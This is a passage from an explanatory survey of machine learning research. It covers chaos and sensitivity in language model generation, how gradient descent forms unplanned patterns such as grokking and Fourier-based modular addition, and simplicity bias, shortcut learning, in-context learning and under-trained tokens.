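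The experiment shows that the text is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't establish that the system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small difference grows on average at each step. Here, the difference can stay small for a long time and still cause a sudden change in the text when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

A further test limited how far back the model could attend. With a window of intermediate length, the two runs never diverged. By the time the perturbed prompt had moved out of the window, both runs had filled it with identical tokens, so the small difference did not persist. With large windows, the model could still attend to the perturbed prompt, and the runs diverged after a delay.

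The researchers also found recurring patterns like those of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of air currents, and fractal structure in the hidden states. They present the fractal dimension as an indicator of structure, not a precise estimate. This part of the study covers a single model.

### Chaos in continuous feedback

Jones avoids the problem of discrete tokens by feeding a continuous quantity back into the model. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding $x$, and its logits $z(x)$ give a probability for every token. The average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, then replaces $x$:

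$$F(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,e_i,\qquad p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x)/T\big),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread. The text does not grow, because each new embedding takes the place of the last. In many runs, Jones also added a fixed vector to the hidden states to steer the model.

Jones measured Lyapunov exponents in this system. For each measurement, Jones ran two copies of the loop that started a millionth apart, and reset their distance to a millionth after every step to keep it small. Jones called a run chaotic if its exponent was above 0.001 and it did not settle into a cycle of 32 steps or fewer. In a detailed scan of Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 30% of the combinations of temperature and steering strength met this test. When Jones continued a random sample of these for 100,000 steps, 74% never settled into a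 cycle. A check with exact derivatives reproduced the exponents to within 0.0041.

Changing the temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of the 14 standard models tested on regular grids. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. As $T$ approaches zero, the average approaches the embedding of the single most probable token. In the limit, the loop can take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat.

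Jones then tested whether chaos makes a loop more sensitive to rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, changing how the GPU grouped the runs into batches altered the most probable tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. When the matrix sizes stayed the same, all the runs were identical bit for bit. Chaotic loops amplify the rounding differences that periodic loops usually shrink. But in BF16, the rounding errors were so large that almost all the runs, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

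The effect on answers is less clear. Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds averaged embeddings back while the context grows, gave different answers to 21% of the 256 school mathematics problems when the batch size changed. When the model fed back only the most probable token, 17.6% of answers changed, which is too close to 21% to show that continuous feedback was responsible. The model also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking, against 89% with an ordinary chain of thought, so many of its answers may already have been unstable. In tests of ordinary sampled answers, Jones found no effect of chaos on accuracy after accounting for problem difficulty.

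Farid's survey seems to contradict itself on whether anyone has measured a Lyapunov exponent for text generation. Its summary table marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones, but its body text states that the exponent over generated tokens has not been measured for language models. That statement concerns ordinary generation, in which the model adds discrete tokens to a growing text. Jones measured an exponent for a different system, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust one. Farid measured exponents in small language models, but across layers rather than over generated tokens.

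To show that ordinary text generation is chaotic, researchers would have to find that small differences grow, on average, before the first token changes. The best evidence so far about what happens before that point comes from Jaca and colleagues, who found that the differences often stayed small or shrank.

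## How gradient descent forms patterns nobody specified

Over thousands of steps, the small weight changes of gradient descent can form orderly patterns, such as a hierarchy of categories or a method of addition, that appear nowhere in the developers' code. In very simple networks, researchers can calculate when each pattern will form.

### How one pattern grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no activation function:

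$$y = W_2W_1x.$$

The second layer adds nothing to what such a network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

The patterns are correlations between inputs and outputs. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern links both animals to the property "can move". A finer one separates the canary, which can fly, from the salmon, which can swim. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into independent parts, finds such patterns in the correlations and gives each a strength $s$, which is larger for patterns that account for more of the data.

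To solve the equations, the researchers assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, that the learning rate is small, and that the starting weights are small and already lined up with the patterns. Each pattern then grows independently. If the first layer carries it with strength $a$ and the second with strength $b$, the network as a whole has learned it with strength $u=ab$. Gradient descent on the squared error $(s-ab)^2$ gives

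$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

Each layer changes in proportion to the strength of the other. While both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow, each speeds up the other, until $u$ approaches $s$ and growth stops. From a starting value $u_0$, the strength at time $t$ is

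$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

and the pattern reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

Suppose two patterns have final strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001. With $\tau=1$, the stronger one reaches half its final strength after $\ln(2999)/6\approx1.33$ time units and the weaker one after $\ln(999)/2\approx3.45$. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength.

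The stronger pattern stays below 10% of its final strength for 0.97 time units, then climbs to 90% in the next 0.73. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the climb. From a start of one millionth, the pattern takes 2.49 time units to reach half strength, and the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.73.

In a network with a single layer of weights that start at zero, the strength of each pattern grows as $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, so every pattern reaches half its final strength after $0.69\tau$, whatever its value of $s$. The plateaus and the order of learning therefore come from multiplying two layers of weights, and don't require non-linear neurons.

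The special starting weights matter little, since simulations that started from small random weights closely followed the same curves. A network with non-linear neurons trained on the same data also followed them closely, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this resemblance probably depends on the task.

In data with a hierarchy, broad distinctions usually have larger values of $s$ than fine ones. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Between these two stages, it can make a mistake that no training example contains. In the 2018 study, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly first rose and then fell. One of the two animals flies, so the broad animal pattern partly links all animals to flying. The finer pattern that cancels this link for the salmon develops later. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never goes through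 such a phase.

### Delayed generalisation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. With half of the division table as training data, a network was almost perfect on the training examples within 1,000 steps. It got very little of the rest of the table right until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to become almost perfect there too.

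The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking". It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, test accuracy lagged less behind training accuracy. For another operation, which combines reorderings of five items, training on about 25% to 30% of the table was close to the minimum needed. In that range, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. For one complicated polynomial, the networks never generalised within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

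### A method of addition made of waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one such network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they worked out from its weights that it adds by treating numbers as angles.

First, the embedding turns each number $a$ into a point on each of several circles, with coordinates $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is how many times the point goes round its circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 113. This network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

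Next, attention and the layer of neurons after it combine the two numbers in accordance with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching identity for the sine. These values describe the point for the sum. Because a circle closes on itself, 130 and 17 land on the same point, and the wrap-around needs no separate step.

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer $c$ a logit that is approximately a weighted sum of

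$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over the five frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For 60 + 70, with equal weights on the frequencies, the right answer 17 scores 5 and its neighbour 18 scores about −2.0. A single frequency would separate the answers much less clearly. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 25 is eight steps from 17 and eight steps at that frequency make almost a whole number of turns. The other four frequencies give 25 a mix of positive and negative scores that mostly cancel, so its total is only 1.4.

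Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so what they removed was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sine and cosine for each frequency, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

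The developers wrote code for a general-purpose transformer, a loss and a training rule, containing nothing about circles or cosines. The same code could have trained the network on a different table. The trigonometric method arose because gradient descent kept adjusting the weights to predict the right answers and weight decay, also part of the training rule, kept shrinking them.

### Gradual change before the sudden rise

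The network's test accuracy rose suddenly after around 10,000 passes through the training data. To see what happened before then, Nanda and colleagues measured two further losses on saved versions of the network. For the first, they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, which showed how well the trigonometric method worked by itself. For the second, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, which showed how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

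For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, ordinary training and test loss barely changed. But the loss measured with the five frequencies removed rose, so the network was coming to depend on them even for examples it had already memorised. The loss measured with only those frequencies kept began to fall. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped.

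The trigonometric method had therefore formed well before the test scores jumped, but memorised answers had been interfering with it on new sums. These measurements required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, so they could explain the jump afterwards but not predict when it would happen.

A similar delay occurs when a network learns parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which a signal grew gradually in the network without affecting the loss curve, and then accuracy rose abruptly.

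### What later work has revised

Studies since 2025 have confirmed the waves but changed parts of the explanation. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had concluded that transformers could learn either of two algorithms, depending on their attention. In the "Clock" algorithm, which matches Nanda and colleagues' description, attention itself computes the angle of the sum, while in the "Pizza" algorithm it only adds the coordinates of the two points.

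In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the published networks and trained many more. In a published "Clock" network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to neurons of one frequency, and the points formed a filled disc, as they do when coordinates are simply added. If the network had computed the angle of the sum at that stage, the points would have formed only the rim. The researchers conclude that the Clock version is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

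The neurons must then supply the multiplication that the trigonometric identity needs. Squaring a sum of two cosines, for example, produces a term with their product:

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=\cos^2A+2\cos A\cos B+\cos^2B.$$

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a ReLU can play this role. The researchers trained a network without attention to add modulo 23, then replaced its ReLUs with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value, but fell to 4.1%, about the level of guessing, with a function that leaves its input unchanged.

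Each neuron in this network used one frequency and gave a noisy answer, but the noise mostly cancelled when the output layer added the 512 neurons' outputs together. In an idealised version with squaring, some noise remains. For the sum of $x$ and $y$, the wrong answers $2x$ and $2y$ get peaks half as high as the right answer's, which is low enough for the softmax to suppress them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports the same general method in transformers and in networks without attention, with up to four layers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. In networks with trainable embeddings or several hidden layers, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure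 in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time.

The general method thus recurs across architectures, but its details depend partly on the starting weights. In the networks that He and colleagues analysed, the starting weights are small and random, and each neuron begins as a mixture of all frequencies. All the frequencies grow in strength at first, but the one that starts out stronger, and whose waves in the two layers are better aligned, grows faster and eventually dominates the neuron. As in Saxe and colleagues' equation, growth leads to faster growth, so a small early lead can determine which frequency dominates.

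*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. The analysis can explain which wave becomes dominant, but not why training on a table of sums produces waves at all.

### Many solutions, one result

Memorising the training sums and adding angles both give perfect training accuracy, so the training data alone cannot explain why a network learns one rather than the other. The rest of the explanation is inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions more often than others that also fit the data.

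Simplicity bias is a well-documented example. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Shah and colleagues, reports experiments on data in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. The simplest feature separates the classes with a single threshold. A more complex one needs two thresholds, because one class occupies a middle band and the other lies on both sides of it.

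The researchers then randomised features in the test data so that those features no longer carried information about the label. When they randomised the simplest feature, the networks' scores fell to about 0.5, which is chance level on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the classes. When they randomised all the other features instead, the score stayed at 1.00. The networks had learned to use only the simplest feature. This held for several architectures, training methods and kinds of starting weights.

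*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks in the same experiments relied on the simple feature rather than the complex one, even when the two classes were closer together along the simple feature. A smaller change could therefore move an input into the other class, although using the complex feature would have made the network harder to fool.

Simplicity is easy to define in data built for the purpose but much harder in other data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the experiments used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), researchers use several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent.

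The preference for simple rules also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the errors it leaves. A short rule that makes some errors can be the better choice when there are few examples, but with many examples a complex rule can avoid enough errors to justify its length. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks given more data moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features, as the theory predicts.

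### The optimiser's share

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can change which pattern dominates even when the data stay the same. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimiser used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4.

Muon adjusts each update so that it is about equally large in all directions. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes all patterns grow at the same speed, so the network finishes learning the weaker ones first. A pattern of strength 3 takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as one of strength 1, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger pattern first.

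The researchers trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. In testing, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained by gradient descent more often classified the image by the digit's shape, while the one trained with Muon more often used the pixel. Neither optimiser was always better. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the network trained by gradient descent relied on it more, and the one trained with Muon did better on digits without it.

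A second experiment used seven sources of input and seven kinds of output, with the same simple mapping behind every combination. Gradient descent and the simplified Muon both perfectly fitted the 14 of 49 combinations used in training. The network trained by gradient descent also got the unseen combinations right, while the one trained by the simplified Muon had memorised the ones it saw.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

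Developers normally choose between networks by their accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. If several different solutions score equally well, developers cannot use this accuracy to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They found that models with equal test scores behaved differently under stress tests, which cover conditions that the ordinary test does not.

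For example, in ordinary test images of the digits with the added pixel, the shape and the pixel always agree, so a network can score well using either. Only images in which the two disagree show which one it uses. *PolyPythias* compared language models and showed that changing the random seed alone can also make a difference.

More test data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because it would still contain no images in which the cues disagree. Developers have to think of the alternative cue before they can test for it.

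### "Without developer intervention"

No developer wrote the cosines into Nanda and colleagues' network or told a classifier to rely on a pixel. In that sense, neural networks learn hidden patterns "without developer intervention", as people sometimes say. But developers chose the conditions under which these patterns formed, and different choices would have led to different results.

Delayed generalisation is a good test because it looks spontaneous. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise on modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Delayed generalisation does not always require weight decay, however. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026)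 analyses a simple setting in which the delay also occurs without it.

Developers can also remove or create the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, eliminated it on algorithmic tasks and produced it on images, text and molecules, where it does not normally appear. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the right training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay in a form of linear regression. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Lee and colleagues made generalisation more than 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient.

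Simplicity bias is adjustable too. *Sometimes less is more* cites networks whose specially designed activation functions make them favour complex solutions instead.

Nobody specifies these patterns, but they have causes and can be controlled. In Saxe and colleagues' network, the data's correlations and the starting weights determine when each pattern appears, and a developer could calculate the order before training began. Nobody has an equation that does this for a large language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers who study the inside of networks have mostly described the mechanisms they find, and have done less to explain how and why those mechanisms form. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) finds no unified explanation even for delayed generalisation in small networks.

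Developers also have only indirect control over which patterns form. They can change the optimiser, the weight decay or the starting weights and see what results, but they usually cannot choose a pattern and write it into the network. In the two-layer linear network, the most direct way to change what the network learns, and in what order, is to change the training data, because the correlations in the data determine every $s$.

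## Which regularities in the training data a model learns

Any large dataset contains many more regularities than a network learns. Whether a network learns a particular one depends on how often it occurs, how well it predicts the right answer, how easily the network can compute it, and whether other examples contradict it.

The simplified loss of Ilyas and colleagues, under which a feature's weight grows in proportion to its correlation with the label, shows how frequency, predictiveness and contradiction combine. Suppose a cue appears in a fraction $q$ of the examples and points to the right one of two classes in a fraction $p$ of those. Let the feature be +1 or −1, depending on which class the cue points to, and 0 where the cue is absent. Its correlation with the label is then

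$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]=q\,\big(p-(1-p)\big)=q\,(2p-1).$$

A cue that appears in half the examples and is right 90% of the time scores 0.4. One that appears in 1% of examples and is always right scores 0.01, so its weight grows forty times more slowly. Counterexamples lower $p$, and a cue that is right only half the time gains no weight, however common it is. The formula leaves out how easily the network can compute the cue, which also matters because gradient descent tends to favour simple features.

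### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcuts differ from overfitted rules, which work on the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples too, so an ordinary test set cannot expose it.

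In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the objects appeared elsewhere. It had learned to classify the objects by location instead of shape, a rule that worked for every training picture.

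The location rule is also easy to compute, because it needs only one weighted sum of the pixels, with positive weights in the two corners for stars and negative weights in the two for moons. Recognising a shape anywhere in the picture requires comparing neighbouring pixels at every position. Counting white pixels also needs only one weighted sum and would have worked, because the moons were smaller, but it separates the classes less widely. If a star had 60 white pixels and a moon 40, counting would give scores of 60 and 40, while weights of +1 and −1 by location would give 60 and −40. The wider separation may be why the network learned location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut.

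Shortcuts in photographs often come from real relationships. Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass but then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A larger collection of similar photographs would mostly add more cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

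A medical case shows how a shortcut can arise when developers combine data from several sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. The researchers suggest that the gap arose because many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, and because the software that labelled their images counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

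The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital system alone scored 0.861. This works because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the other images came from NIH.

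A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the researchers found that most regions of an image contained enough information to identify the hospital.

This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The network's high score on the combined images does not prove that it did, either. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images, which could not learn from them how pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, also scored higher on the combined images (0.862) than on those from Mount Sinai (0.802) or NIH (0.717) alone.

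Zech and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing the data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the share of cases from each system varied. They trained a new network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
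|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but this gain did not carry over to images from Indiana. When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals, the networks scored almost the same on both sets of images. Since the researchers varied only the rates, the link between hospital and pneumonia is the likely cause of the gap. The size of the drop on the Indiana images is less certain because they include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

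A model can learn such shortcuts even when its training data come from a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency images from inpatient ones without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

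### Sentence patterns as cues to the answer

Text contains shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models link topics to sequences of parts of speech, which they call syntactic templates. "Where is Paris located?" and "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" have the same template.

The researchers fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on facts derived from Wikipedia, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own template. In testing, they kept the template but replaced its words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same parts of speech. They also tested paraphrases, which changed the template. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy with the template used for that kind of fact in training, followed by the accuracy with a template from another kind.

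| Model size | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Using antonyms in a prompt hardly lowered accuracy, even though they reverse its meaning or make it nonsensical, as in "Where is Paris undefined?". Putting a fact into another template lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 points, except with random words and paraphrases. If the models had only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the template should not have lowered accuracy.

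In the study, a familiar template was rarely enough by itself to produce the expected answer. With random words in the template, the models gave that answer only 13% to 24% of the time, as when one answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

The training data also made templates useful for predicting answers. Shaib and colleagues worded every template as a neutral statement that two things are associated, so that the words would not reveal the topic. For some facts, the template may have been the only sign of whether the answer should be a country's capital or its continent. The experiment therefore shows that models learn a link between template and topic when it is perfectly reliable, but not that they rely more on templates than on meaning when both are informative.

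The researchers also tested models on existing training tasks. One task asks for the sentiment of a short text. When given synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was right 85% of the time in familiar templates and 48% in others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. A template counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so any model whose answers vary with wording would show some gap. Of the models tested, only OLMo is known to have trained on these tasks. The study did not include reasoning models.

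The training method can affect how much a model relies on superficial cues. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tests models on stories that require them to work out what characters think. The researchers changed a word, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped. The models were not sensitive enough to this small change, and their accuracy fell. In two comparisons, models fine-tuned on example answers lost 17.1% and 14.1% in accuracy, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.9% and 4.7%.

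### Data that produce an ability

The statistics of the data can also determine whether a network acquires a general skill. One such skill is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. Language models acquired it even though neither their architecture nor their training objective was designed for it.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated the origin of in-context learning using handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth kind of character had already appeared three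 times among the first eight, so the network could also copy its label from there.

To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed the network four examples each of two kinds of character it had never seen, with an arbitrary label for each kind. They then asked it to label another example of one of the two, so guessing would be right half the time. In a separate test, they used familiar characters whose labels did not appear in the sequence, so the network had to recall the labels from its weights.

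Increasing either the share of bursty sequences or the number of classes improved in-context learning but made recall from the weights worse. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when the researchers rotated and mirrored the characters to make 12,800 classes. In-context learning emerged only when the data had both burstiness and many rare classes.

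A likely reason is that copying and recall compete to reduce the same loss. Every bursty sequence gives the network practice in copying, whichever character it contains. A stored label helps only when its character comes up, which happens about once in 100 sequences when there are 100 classes, but once in 12,800 when there are 12,800. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to store the labels even at the same number of exposures per class.

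In these experiments, all classes were equally common overall, whereas a few words are very frequent and most are rare. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the $k$-th most common item is proportional to $1/k^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ close to 1 in many languages. With 1,600 classes and $\alpha=1$, the ten most common classes would make up about 37% of the data.

When Chan and colleagues trained on such data, the balance between the two skills depended on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, where all classes are equally common, the network learned labels from the sequence but did not memorise them. Near $\alpha=1$, the same network could recall the ten most common classes and still learn new ones from the sequence. It did not memorise the rare classes at any setting. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not acquire in-context learning from the same data, so the ability also depends on the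 architecture.

### Data that make unlikely answers harder

Frequent patterns help a language model predict text, but they can mislead it when the right answer is unusual. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that models trained to predict the next word would do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

Their tests of GPT-4 supported the prediction. The model reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of such messages when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.

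How common a task is also affected GPT-4's accuracy. It correctly decoded one message encoded with a shift of 13, but when the researchers encoded the same message with a shift of 12, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two ciphers are equally complex, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text.

A model can give a wrong word a higher probability than the right one because the wrong word is more common. Suppose the model's decoding favours the right word by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 50 times as likely in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds are 10 to 50, so the right word gets a probability of 17%. If the decoding favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, its probability would be 95%. More reliable computation therefore reduces the effect of word frequency but does not remove it.

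Results for early reasoning models are consistent with this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

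Rare tasks could also take more work even when accuracy was nearly the same. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the later reasoning model o4-mini was much better than GPT-4o at Atbash, a cipher that is less common in training text than the ordinary letter shift. These results show a clear improvement on unusual tasks, but they do not measure how much a task's rarity still affects the newest models.

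A model may favour some answers even when the input contains no evidence for any of them. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small language models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model consistently favoured some over others. The models' preferences differed, so they cannot all simply reflect how common each shift is on the internet.

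Similar errors occur with images. *CDH-Bench* (2026) reports that nearly all the vision-language models it tested were less accurate on images that contradict common sense than on matching normal ones. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), models at first gave almost no probability to many correct counts that conflicted with their training, but including sixteen examples in the prompt raised those probabilities substantially.

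### Tokens that are almost absent from training

A gap in the training data can make a model sensitive to a single token. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before they train the model, and they may build it from a different collection of text. A username that is common in that collection can become a token even if it hardly ever appears in the training text. Researchers call such tokens under-trained.

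In models with separate weights for input and output tokens, the embedding of a token affects the loss only when that token appears in the input. If it never appears, its embedding stays at its random starting value, except that weight decay may shrink it. The output side works differently. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit $z_i$ is

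$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}p_i-1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the right next token,}\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a token is never the correct next token in training, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is always positive, so gradient descent keeps lowering that logit. The model learns not to output the token without learning how to process it as input.

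When such a token appears in a prompt, the later layers receive an embedding they never learned to handle. The model may treat it as a different word or write something unrelated. Training has also made the model very unlikely to repeat the token correctly when a user asks it to. One unusual token can therefore disrupt an answer even if the model's answers are stable under ordinary rewording. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) covers how to detect these tokens automatically. Their weights can help identify them, because training changes those weights differently from the weights of common tokens.

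### Tracing a behaviour to the data

The most direct way to test whether some data caused a behaviour is to remove or change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Zech and colleagues did this by varying the pneumonia rates. Shaib and colleagues did part of this in 2025 by adding a known link between templates and topics and testing for it. One could fine-tune the same models on the same facts with the templates shuffled to measure how much that link contributed.

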